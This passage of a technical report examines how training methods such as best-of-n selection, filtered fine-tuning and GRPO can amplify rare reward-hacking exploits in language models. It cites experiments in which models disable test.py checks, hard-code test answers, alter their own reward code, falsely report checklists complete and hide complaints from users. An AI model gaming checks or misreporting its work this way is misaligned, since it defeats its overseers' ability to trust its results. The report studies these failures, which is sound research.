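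"From Language to Programs" compares expected reward, the objective in REINFORCE, with maximum marginal likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of passing. These correspond to p and log p. The logarithm evens out the weight between examples, but within an example both objectives weight each passing program by its current probability. If a spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the gradient under either objective.

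The search for programs has the same bias. Both methods mainly find programs that are already probable under the model, and an untrained model gives more probability to short programs, which are often spurious. The search may never find the correct program, in which case its probability stays low.

Guu and colleagues made the search more random and changed the weights. If q(z) is a passing program's share of the probability of all passing programs, their "meritocratic" rule replaces it with

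q_β(z) = q(z)^β / Σ q(z′)^β, summed over all passing programs z′

With β = 1 this is maximum marginal likelihood. With β = 0 every passing program counts equally. They compared the weightings on three sets of tasks, with the same randomized search throughout. The figures are the median share of correct final scenes after five instructions, over five training runs:

| Weighting | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
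|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Marginal likelihood (β = 1) | 48.3% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
| β = 0.25 | 48.9% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| Equal weights (β = 0) | 46.3% | 23.5% | 42.4% |

Policy gradient can do better than the zeros in the first row. In a separate comparison, REINFORCE with ordinary sampling and some added random exploration reached 44.6%, 37.3% and 33.9%. Equal weights helped a lot on Scene, which has the most complicated programs, but hurt on Tangrams, and no single β was best everywhere.

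In one training example from Scene, the instruction described a man by his shirt and hat. The model trained with marginal likelihood and ordinary search gave 88.7% of its probability to a program that instead identified him by his position in the row. The model trained with randomized search and equal weights gave 12.2% to its most likely program, which was correct, and spread the rest over many others. The first model had the higher expected reward on this example, but on new scenes its programs identified people only by position.

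Extra weight for rare successes helped in that setting because the wrong answers were common and the right ones rare. The same rule does harm when the rare success is an exploit. If an exploit accounts for 0.2% of the probability of passing and a single honest solution accounts for the rest, β = 0.25 raises the exploit's weight to 17%, and β = 0 raises it to 50%. Guu and colleagues note that with exhaustive search, β = 0 amounts to supervised learning on the set of all passing programs. The deduplication Yuan and colleagues used for rejection sampling is close to this.

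Lochab and colleagues have revived the idea for GRPO. Their method gives part of the advantage to the less likely accepted answers, and the optimal model under their objective spreads its probability evenly over everything the verifier accepts. On five mathematics benchmarks, the method raised the average chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO, depending on the model. But if a verifier accepts three honest strategies and one exploit, the optimal model uses the exploit a quarter of the time.

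Guu and colleagues also explain why training can come to favor correct programs even when spurious ones are favored on each example. A program that translates "yellow hat" correctly works in every scene with a yellow hat, so the updates from different examples reinforce each other. Spurious programs follow no consistent pattern, so their updates tend to cancel. The idealized calculations leave out this transfer between prompts. With test tampering, the transfer would reinforce the exploit, because the edit that makes test.py return True is the same for every Countdown problem, while the correct arithmetic differs each time. A real model could learn to tamper much faster than the single-prompt calculations suggest.

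### When the exploit scores higher than honest work

Training on answers accepted by a pass-or-fail verifier doesn't systematically favor an exploit over honest solutions, but best-of-n selection does if the exploit scores higher.

As the earlier calculation for a single round showed, best-of-n misses a top-scoring exploit only with probability (1 − h)^n. If the model learns to match the selected answers exactly, this is the new probability of not cheating. The next round raises it to the power n again, so after t rounds

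probability of the exploit = 1 − (1 − h)^(nᵗ)

Sessa and colleagues state the general principle behind this, which is that M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^M on the original model. For an exploit that starts at h = 0.0001, the probabilities are:

| Rounds | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.006 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
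| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.0032 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With n = 8, the exploit's probability is 5% after three rounds, low enough that a spot check could miss it, and 96% after five. A lower starting probability delays the rise only slightly, because each round multiplies a small probability by n. An exploit starting at one in a billion would pass 50% in the tenth round instead of the fifth.

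Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually leads a model to over-optimize the reward, and they recommend repeated rounds with a small n partly for that reason. A small n slows over-optimization and leaves more time to stop, but it doesn't change the end result. With n = 2, the exploit still reaches 96% after 15 rounds.

The formula assumes that the model learns the average result of selection, which takes many samples. On a single prompt with eight rollouts, an exploit with h = 0.0001 does not appear 99.92% of the time, and a model that fitted only the winner would then lose the exploit. The recursion is realistic when many prompts share the exploit and the model generalizes across them. With 10,000 such prompts, the first round selects about eight exploits, or 0.08% of the kept set. If the model then cheats at that rate on every prompt, the second round selects about 64 exploits.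 With only 100 prompts, the first round has a 92% chance of selecting none.

What matters most is how the exploit scores relative to honest work. If the two tie for the top score, selection leaves their ratio unchanged. If honest work scores highest and the model produces it half the time, best-of-8 raises its share to 99.6% in one round.

Best-of-n selects an exploit that scores slightly higher than the honest answers as reliably as one that scores far higher. The size of the lead does matter under the selection rule that Ferbach and colleagues study, where a higher reward only makes an answer more likely to win, with odds that depend on the difference in reward. With very many candidates, each round multiplies the exploit's odds against an honest answer by e^Δ, where Δ is its lead in reward. An exploit that starts with probability 0.0001 needs ten rounds to pass 50% if Δ = 1, and 93 rounds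 if Δ = 0.1.

Plain policy gradient amplifies a rare exploit much more slowly at first than best-of-n does. In the softmax model with two answers, the log-odds of a higher-scoring exploit rise at a rate proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the exploit's probability. The log-odds therefore rise about 900 times more slowly for an exploit at 0.0001 than for one at 0.1. Best-of-n at first multiplies both probabilities by nearly the same factor.

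Reinforcement learning can have the same effect if the trainer runs it to its optimum. It usually maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by KL divergence. Sessa and colleagues show that the best-of-n distribution exactly solves one such problem, in which the reward is based on an answer's rank and the penalty strength is 1/(n − 1). Ferbach and colleagues find that t rounds of their softer selection, with very many candidates, give the same result as penalized reinforcement learning with a penalty strength of 1/t, so adding rounds has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

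The exploit keeps growing when each round samples from the model trained in the previous round. Restarting training from the original weights does not stop this, because the kept samples carry the extra exploits over. Sampling from the original model every round keeps the exploit at 0.0008 with n = 8, but it also limits the gain in quality, since, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes, one round can make a model only as good as best-of-n on the model it started from.

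A penalty for moving away from a reference model can also limit how common an exploit becomes. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, measure the penalty from the original model in every round, rather than from the previous round's model as some other methods do. With the original model as the reference, the optimum stays the same however many rounds the trainer runs, but the exploit can still be common at that optimum. If the exploit's reward is 1 higher than an honest answer's and the penalty strength is 0.1, its odds relative to the honest answer rise by a factor of about 22,000, which raises its probability from 0.0001 to 0.69.

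## Experiments that trained on accepted exploits

The calculations so far rest on simplified models. A proper test would train on exploits that differ only in how likely the model was to produce them, and would also run policy gradient from the same starting model against the same verifier for comparison. None of the experiments described here does both, but they show what real language models learn from training data that includes accepted exploits. The results range from almost no effect to cheating on nearly every problem.

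### A teacher's exploits pass the filter

The best-measured case is the Countdown task, where a short program can identify every exploit exactly. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and followed the common practice of keeping those that passed test.py. Of the 15,599 that remained, about 1.2%, or roughly 187, were exploits. The model occasionally cheated, without being asked to, when it couldn't find a correct expression, so the exploits came from the problems it found hardest.

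They fine-tuned smaller open-weight models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on the kept solutions for five epochs. They then trained these models with GRPO on new Countdown problems, using eight rollouts per problem and rewarding only passed tests and correct formatting. For comparison, they ran GRPO on eight models without fine-tuning them first.

Under GRPO alone, only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the loophole was open throughout.

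Fine-tuning on the filtered solutions changed this for several of the six models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to cheat within 100 GRPO steps. Their cheating rates peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same exploits but stayed near zero, which Khalifa and colleagues tentatively attribute to differences in its earlier training.

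### GRPO did the amplifying

Right after fine-tuning, the models' cheating rates were still close to zero. Imitating data with 1.2% exploits should produce a rate of roughly 1%. Fine-tuning on the filtered data taught the models the exploit, and the policy-gradient stage then raised the cheating rate to 96%.

An exploit rate of 1% gives GRPO plenty to reinforce. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one exploit 7.7% of the time, and a batch of 32 problems contains two or three on average. If the other seven rollouts in a group fail, the exploit gets an advantage of √7, about 2.6. Before fine-tuning, the same model may have tampered so rarely that GRPO had no exploits to reward.

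This doesn't fit the single-prompt calculation, in which an exploit at 1% should lose to honest arithmetic on any problem the model can often solve. The mismatch probably arises because the calculation leaves out transfer between problems, and the same edit to test.py works on all of them.

The way the models cheated supports that explanation. After both stages, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exploits disabled the check in test.py. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat under GRPO alone, never touched that file and instead changed the target to a number it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the exploits in the fine-tuning data taught a particular way to cheat as well as a tendency to do so. These are different models, so some of the contrast may not come from the data. But the exploits clearly mattered, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated when the researchers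 removed them before fine-tuning.

The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, where the models could see up to three tests per problem. A language model checked for programs that hard-coded the expected answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of these among programs that passed the visible tests rose from 3% before training to 38% after fine-tuning and GRPO. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after GRPO.

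### The share of exploits or their number

In a further test, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and replaced honest ones with exploits until these made up 5%, 10% or 20%. They then ran GRPO on three small models. More exploits meant an earlier start to the cheating, and in two of the three models a higher final rate:

| Approximate cheating rate reached under GRPO | 5% exploits | 10% or 20% exploits |
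|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

Khalifa and colleagues attribute the differences to the share of exploits. They contrast this with earlier work on data poisoning, in which a fixed number of bad examples was enough regardless of dataset size. But every set in their test had 2,000 solutions, so the number of exploits rose with the share, from 100 at 5% to 400 at 20%, and the test alone can't separate the two effects.

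The full dataset contained about 187 exploits, and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on it. The same model reached about 80% after training on only 100 exploits in the smaller set. This suggests that the share of exploits matters more than their number, although the full dataset also gave the model far more practice at honest arithmetic.

Qwen2.5-3B reached an exploit rate of about 60% under GRPO alone, higher than in any of its results after fine-tuning on contaminated data. These results come from separate experiments, but they suggest that fine-tuning on mostly honest solutions can protect a model from an exploit it would otherwise have found by itself. The honest examples may have raised its success rate enough for honest arithmetic to compete with the exploit.

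Countdown-Code does not isolate the effect of rarity. The students were very unlikely to produce the teacher's exploits, but there was no comparison group trained on the same number of exploits that the students already produced themselves. The runs with GRPO alone serve as a policy-gradient control, but no run replaced GRPO with further rounds of filtered fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show which method would have amplified the 1% faster. It does support the earlier concern that a student can pick up its teacher's exploits through distillation.

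### Exploits that appear only after several attempts

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, had a model generate its own exploits. They worked mainly with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now long-outdated OpenAI model, and with five tasks that Denison and colleagues had designed earlier that year. The tasks range from mild to serious misconduct. In them, the model can agree with a user's philosophical opinions, overrate the user's bad poems, report in two similar tasks that an unfinished checklist is complete, and alter the code that computes its own reward. They used the last task only for testing.

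On the second checklist task, gpt-4o-mini never cheated in 10,240 single attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues then gave it several attempts in one conversation. After each failure, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to improve and tried again. Of these multi-attempt rollouts, 2% ended in a successful exploit. For stronger models, the rate was as high as 97%.

More tries alone can't account for the 2%. There were zero exploits in 10,240 attempts, so the true rate was very probably below 0.03%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one exploit less than 0.3% of the time. Seeing the reward and reflecting on it must have made the exploit several times more likely.

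These rollouts then became training data. In the multi-attempt version of expert iteration, the model had up to five attempts at a task, and the trainer added the attempt that passed the reward threshold to a kept set. The trainer then fine-tuned the model on that set and moved on to the next task. In every test, the model had a single attempt, with no reflection.

This experiment comes closest of those here to training on a sample without regard to its original probability. The model reached the exploit only after failing and thinking about why, and fine-tuning then taught it to produce the exploit straight away. STaR does much the same when it trains on a hinted solution with the hint removed from the prompt. Neither method corrects for the change of prompt.

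### Three runs of each method

McKee-Reid and colleagues compared this with standard expert iteration, which gives the model one attempt per rollout. Both methods had the same budget of output tokens for each task, 2.2 million in total. Each method ran three times with different random seeds, and a run stopped if a task yielded fewer than ten accepted attempts. The table gives the number accepted:

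| Task | Single attempt (runs 1, 2, 3) | Several attempts (runs 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with opinions | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overrating poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| First checklist task | under 10, under 10, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Second checklist task | not reached, not reached, 342 | 78, 144, not reached |

Where the exploit was common, single attempts produced more data, because reflection uses tokens. Making several attempts helped most on the poems. On the first checklist task, runs of the same method differed about as much as the methods did.

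In two of the three multi-attempt runs, the trained model very rarely altered its own reward code, a task it had never trained on. This never happened with single attempts, but only one single-attempt run completed the curriculum, and a model that cheats in 0.1% of attempts has about a one-in-three chance of never cheating in a test of 1,024 attempts. The evidence that the multi-attempt data made the difference is therefore weak. An earlier preprint by McKee-Reid and colleagues stated that such data increases the model's tendency to learn exploits, while the later version says only that it may.

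They list serious limitations. They fine-tuned only one model, on a small budget and with the default settings of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the results varied a lot between runs. The tasks have no honest way to earn a high reward, so every accepted attempt is an exploit, whereas exploits would be a small part of the data in a realistic pipeline. They note that Denison and colleagues got similar results with a version of the tasks that partly corrects for this.

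The comparison varies how the exploits arose, so it is more direct evidence about rarity than Countdown-Code. But the number of examples and the tasks the model reached also vary, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rarity either. It also has no policy-gradient control.

### Nineteen examples

The largest jump reported in the preprint came from the plain single-attempt method. By the third task of its third run, the model cheated on the first checklist task in 2 of 1,024 test attempts. The trainer found 19 successes within the token budget and fine-tuned the model on them for 95 updates (five passes with a batch size of one). The model's cheating rate on the second checklist task, which it had not yet trained on, then rose from 1.07% to 84.66%.

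The two checklist tasks are nearly identical, so we can learn little from this result about how far cheating spreads, but it does show how fast a filter can make a rare behavior the usual one when it keeps no honest solutions. In the softmax model, the exploit rate keeps rising toward 100% under those conditions, and a rate of 85% after 95 updates is consistent with that.

Chance also affected the results. In the other two single-attempt runs, the model cheated on the first checklist task in 1 of 1,024 test attempts instead of 2. Training stopped because there were fewer than ten successes, the researchers' cut-off, and the model cheated in at most 0.1% of attempts on the second checklist task. The run that passed the cut-off had only a few more accepted samples, but its model usually cheated.

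Policy gradient might well have done the same, since it would have sampled the first exploits equally often. In the softmax example from the previous section, reusing one exploit reduced the sampling needed by only about a third. Nobody ran GRPO or REINFORCE on these tasks from the same starting point, so we don't know how much reuse contributed.

### Fifteen rounds of best-of-five

Expert iteration over many rounds had a more modest effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In 2024, researchers trained it on four datasets of multiple-choice questions in which the dishonest answer earned the higher reward. For example, the model could earn that reward by agreeing with a user's opinion or factual mistake, or by picking the answer for which the grader had promised the most points. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to each of 400 questions, and the researchers fine-tuned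 it on the highest-scoring answer to each. The model reasoned in a scratchpad, which did not affect the reward.

The researchers then tested the model on four datasets it had not trained on, which offered more serious ways to cheat, such as choosing an unethical action to win approval, preferring code that passes a faulty test to code that works, and hiding a complaint about itself from its user. Averaged over these datasets, the model cheated 2.6 times as often as before training. The rate rose by 19 percentage points on the code questions and by 1 point on the hidden complaints.

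The factor of 2.6 is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If it is the ratio of the average rates, then increases of 1 to 19 points imply that the model cheated on roughly 3% to 9% of the test questions at the start and 9% to 24% at the end. The exploits were therefore too common, even at the start, to count as the rare hacks this report is about. Most questions offered only two answers, and the researchers say models sometimes picked the dishonest one without trying to misbehave.

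The rise is also far slower than the best-of-n formula would give for questions in the training set. An exploit that starts at 5% and always scores highest should reach 72% after two rounds of best-of-five and more than 99% after three. On new kinds of questions, the average exploit rate was still below 25% after 15 rounds. Selection evidently had a much weaker effect on unfamiliar tasks, although training also made the model reason more often in writing about what the user believed and how a grader would judge the answer, which could help the effect spread.

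One side experiment separates the effect of filtering from the effect of fine-tuning. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer questions on which users had stated an opinion. They fine-tuned one copy on 500 of its own answers that agreed with the user, and another on 500 unfiltered answers. The copy trained on filtered answers cheated more than the other on all the datasets except the code questions and the hidden complaints. Training on the model's own output can't fully explain this difference, so the selection must have contributed. But agreeing with users was already common for the model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. It also has no policy-gradient control. The researchers suggested repeating the work with one because training methods may differ in how well they pick up rare, highly rewarded behavior.

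### Some model families hardly generalize

At least one model besides Llama-3.1-8B also resisted. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. EleutherAI fine-tuned models for ten passes over 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13.

When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still cheated in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B cheated in under 5%. Both models had evidently learned how to cheat, but only GPT-OSS 20B had also become inclined to do it unasked.

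EleutherAI had tried reinforcement learning first, mostly on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent cheating was buggy code that passed a thin set of tests. EleutherAI suspects a common cause, which is that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to cheat from one coding problem to another.

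The model family can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 3 4B learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone in *Steering RL Training*. Before training, it cheated or tried to cheat in only 0.09% of cases. Every problem in that experiment had the same loophole, as in Countdown-Code, whereas EleutherAI's problems contain 26 kinds of exploit. If one exploit works on every problem, each success reinforces it for all of them. With 26 kinds, a model has to generalize the idea of cheating before success with one exploit reinforces the others. This is an inference from the two designs, and nobody has tested it by changing only the number of loopholes.

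The result for Qwen 3 4B also counts against a simple version of the case against filtering, because policy gradient amplified an exploit that began at less than one in a thousand. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, report that two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, also reliably learned to cheat this way in varied exploitable coding environments, and that the cheating carried over to environments with a different structure. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the rate of cheating.

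EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment does not isolate the effect of rarity, because every training example was an exploit. Its reinforcement-learning runs used different models, so they are not a matched control for the fine-tuning runs. A later Qwen3-8B model for the same problem set learned about exploits from documents instead. According to its model card, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, it trained on about 70,000 general documents about reward hacking and 2,973 about these particular exploits before any reinforcement learning.

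Other fine-tuning experiments use data made up largely or entirely of exploits. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on exploits that do little harm raised successful cheating on seriously harmful tasks from 28% to 78%, with a larger effect in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes transfer easier. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* uses 1,073 dialogues in which GPT-4o games a stated criterion on a minor task. Such datasets show what a model can learn when accepted exploits dominate the data, but not whether one exploit among a hundred honest solutions would matter. The 28% starting rate in the first experiment is also too high to represent a rare hack.

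### Exploits in the accepted data of current agents

The share of exploits in a realistic kept set would depend on the model and its environment. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) provides one estimate. It tests agents that propose several actions at each step and let a second model pick the most promising one. Such a selector might favor shortcuts, so the researchers had a judge examine all 2,300 attempts that passed. The judge flagged 17 (0.7%) as exploits, with at most three in any one setting. No setting with the selector differed significantly from its baseline.

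Nobody trained on these attempts. If someone had, the share of exploits in the training data would have been a little over half the 1.2% in Countdown-Code's filtered data from o4-mini, assuming the judge missed few. That 1.2% is therefore not an unrealistic level of contamination. But Countdown-Code has a single loophole and short answers, and it is hard to know whether 17 assorted exploits in long agent transcripts would teach a model anything as consistent.

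Removing every exploit may not be enough if the kept answers were generated under a different prompt from the one used in training. Azarbal's summary of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that this mismatch can make a model cheat more even when the outcomes are perfectly labelled. A filter that checks only the final answer would not catch this. McKee-Reid and colleagues made a similar change of context when they moved an exploit from a long conversation to a first attempt.

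The nearest example from a production system involves a harmless verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins so often. Training had rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained these words. The words then became more frequent in the models' rollouts, and OpenAI strengthened the habit by reusing rollouts as supervised fine-tuning data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. No verifier was fooled, but a reward hack would spread through the same loop. As in Countdown-Code, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning worked together, but here reinforcement learning first made the habit common and fine-tuning on the reused rollouts then passed it on.

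## Direct comparisons of filtered fine-tuning and policy gradient

A few studies have run both filtered fine-tuning and policy gradient on the same task with the same verifier. They mostly measure accuracy, and their false positives are ordinary wrong answers, so they can't show how each method responds to a rare exploit. They do show how much a false success harms training under each method, and which method learns more from a rare genuine success.

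### What a wrong example costs a filter

The most careful test of verifier errors is by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. They trained Qwen3-4B on introductory coding problems from APPS, starting from a version that solved 20.4% of held-out problems. They built several training sets of 944 programs from one large pool of samples. They matched the number of programs per problem across sets, so that only the verifier's errors differed. The table compares each set with one that contained only correct programs, over eight training runs.

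| Error in the filter | Change in held-out accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the kept programs are wrong | −1.58 | −2.23 to −0.95 |
| Three quarters of the correct programs are hidden | −0.03 | −0.74 to +0.63 |
| A 25% error budget, split between the two kinds | −0.87 | −1.56 to −0.18 |

Hiding correct programs did no measurable harm because the pool held 48 samples per problem, so other correct programs could replace them. With a smaller pool, the same error would have removed whole problems from the data.

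In a second experiment, with 1,300 kept programs, wrong programs reduced the gain in accuracy roughly in proportion to their share. Accuracy rose by 7.39 points when all the programs were correct, by 3.59 when half were, and by 1.89 when a quarter were. A wrong program therefore did little harm beyond taking the place of a correct one. Training on a set with no correct programs left single-attempt accuracy unchanged, although it lowered the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 3.2 points.

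An exploit could do more harm than that. These programs failed in different ways on different problems, so the model had no single habit to learn from them, as it would from an edit that disables test.py. Failing programs were also already common for the model, which at first failed about four attempts in five. The experiment measures how much false positives harm a filter's results, but it doesn't test whether rare ones do more harm.

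### The same errors under GRPO

Zhou and colleagues then replaced filtered fine-tuning with GRPO. They used 50 problems that the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts and trained eight models with each of three verifiers. One verifier was accurate, one also accepted a quarter of the wrong programs, and one rejected a quarter of the correct ones.

| | Accurate | Accepts a quarter of wrong programs | Rejects a quarter of correct programs |
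|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with identical rewards | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.293 | 0.318 | 0.405 |
| Average reward of the rollouts, rescored accurately | 0.696 | 0.629 | 0.608 |

Here the wrongly rejected programs did more damage, because GRPO keeps rejected rollouts and lowers their probability, so a false negative penalizes correct work. In a filtered pipeline, a false negative only leaves out a correct example, which another can replace, while a false positive adds a wrong example to the dataset, which the model then imitates.

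Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct. With an accurate verifier, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. If the verifier wrongly rejects two, the six accepted programs get an advantage of +0.58 and the two rejected ones get −1.73, so the model learns to avoid two correct solutions. When the verifier rejects a quarter of correct programs, 90% of all-correct groups contain at least one wrongly rejected program. False positives can't occur in these groups, because they contain no wrong programs.

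On held-out problems, the models trained with false negatives scored 1.90 points lower than those trained with false positives. The interval for this difference (−5.08 to +0.96) includes zero, so the results are consistent with the training signal but do not confirm it.

Other GRPO experiments found the opposite order, with false positives lowering scores more than false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports an average score of 48.4 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an accurate verifier, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives. *Checking the Checkers* cites code-generation runs that scored 20.8 with an accurate verifier, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. According to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), GRPO's direction and speed depend only on the Youden index, which is the share of correct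 answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Each of these comparisons held that index equal, so the theory predicts no difference.

The difficulty of the problems may explain the disagreement. About 70% of rollouts are correct in Zhou and colleagues' runs, so rejecting a quarter of the correct ones changes 17.5% of all rewards, while accepting a quarter of the wrong ones changes 7.5%. On problems that the model usually fails, false positives would outnumber false negatives. If this explanation is right, Zhou and colleagues' ranking of the two errors by harm holds for moderately hard problems but not for the hard ones, where exploits matter most.

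All of these errors were random, so the model couldn't learn to cause them. The damage under GRPO is much greater when it can. In *Checking the Checkers*, the verifier for arithmetic tasks accepted wrong answers if they contained a certain trigger. With the trigger "python", accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time.

### Rare successes on hard problems

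If filtered fine-tuning amplifies rare successes more strongly than policy gradient does, it should also do so when the successes are honest. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) provides a test with a synthetic task. The model gets a range of integers, filters and transforms it in several steps, and reports a single number, such as the median of what remains.

Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with both methods, using the same prompts and the same verifier. For the filtered runs, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per prompt from the base model, once, and kept the correct ones. GRPO drew 64 new answers at each of 300 steps. On the sets of 100 prompts, each method therefore used 19,200 rollouts. Chaudhry tried nine training settings for each filtered run and only one for GRPO, so that poor tuning of the filtered runs couldn't explain a GRPO win. The base model scored 67.3% on the test problems.

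| Training prompts | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| 73 that the base model sometimes solves | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

GRPO's answers were longer and ran into the length limit more often. GRPO still leads by 6.0 to 7.8 points when every cut-off answer is counted against it and in favour of the filter.

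Hard problems, which the base model solved at most once in eight attempts, accounted for most of GRPO's gain over the base model, and for 85% of it with mixed prompts. On the hard test problems, the base model scored 29.0%, the filtered models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%.

The kept set helps explain why. Hard prompts made up 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, or 7.5%. Chaudhry pooled the answers with equal weight, so a rare success had no extra influence, whereas GRPO gives it some extra influence. GRPO also stops training on prompts the model has mastered. On the mixed prompts, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end. The filtered run's four passes over its fixed dataset did not make up for the shortage of hard examples.

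Given 64 attempts, the base model already solved 98.0% of the first 100 test problems, slightly more than the GRPO models did. GRPO made these occasional successes reliable, which is what critics of filtered fine-tuning fear filtering will do to an exploit. So filtering does not always amplify rare successes more than GRPO does.

Some of GRPO's advantage came from sampling the current model. Chaudhry ran three rounds of filtered fine-tuning on the 73 selected prompts, drawing new answers from the latest model each time. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points (about 30%) of the 10.9-point gap. This estimate is rough, because repeating an evaluation on another machine changed scores by up to 2.3 points and the three-round run also took more training steps. GRPO's remaining 7.7-point lead could come from penalizing failures, drawing new samples 300 times instead of three, using a higher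 learning rate or generating more rollouts on this set.

The result depends on how the filter weights its data. Chaudhry notes that limiting the samples per prompt or balancing them across difficulty levels might narrow the gap. A quota like DART-Math's would have reversed the balance of the kept set. The rare successes here were also genuine solutions to separate problems, so they lacked an exploit's advantage of working on every problem.

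### Filtering with fresh samples

When the trainer samples new answers at every iteration, filtering's scores come much closer to GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues used a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems and sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems per iteration. Their version of RAFT kept all the correct answers instead of one per problem. RAFT++ added the probability ratio and clipping used in PPO. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

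| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 14.0% |
| RAFT | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| RAFT++ | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| REINFORCE | 52.9% | 23.4% |
| PPO | 51.8% | 27.0% |
| GRPO | 53.9% | 29.4% |

RAFT++ finished within two points of GRPO on both models, and on Llama even plain RAFT beat REINFORCE. The contrast with Chaudhry's results suggests that stale data causes much of filtered fine-tuning's disadvantage, although the tasks and the number of prompts also differ.

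The methods did differ in how varied the model's answers remained. Xiong and colleagues tracked *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. RAFT++ also learned faster at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. They think that training only on successes narrows the model's range of answers too quickly for it to keep finding new solutions. Raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy higher and improved RAFT++'s later results, which supports that explanation.

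This loss of variety could make a model that has converged on honest solutions less likely to find an exploit later. But if an exploit is among the early successes that training reinforces, the model could have fewer alternatives to replace it. Xiong and colleagues did not measure cheating.

Their experiment is also a weak test of how much extra weight a rare success gets. With only four answers per problem, a success-averaged update can give a rare success at most four times its REINFORCE weight, and GRPO can give it at most 1.7 times. In a separate comparison, dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. Most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE came from ignoring problems where every answer was wrong, which their version of REINFORCE penalized.

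### Cheating without a filter

Even without an offline filter, policy gradient can produce a model that cheats. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models multi-step tasks in a sandbox with files and a command line. The tasks had honest solutions but also offered shortcuts, such as reading the grader's notes or faking an intermediate result. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning, and trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

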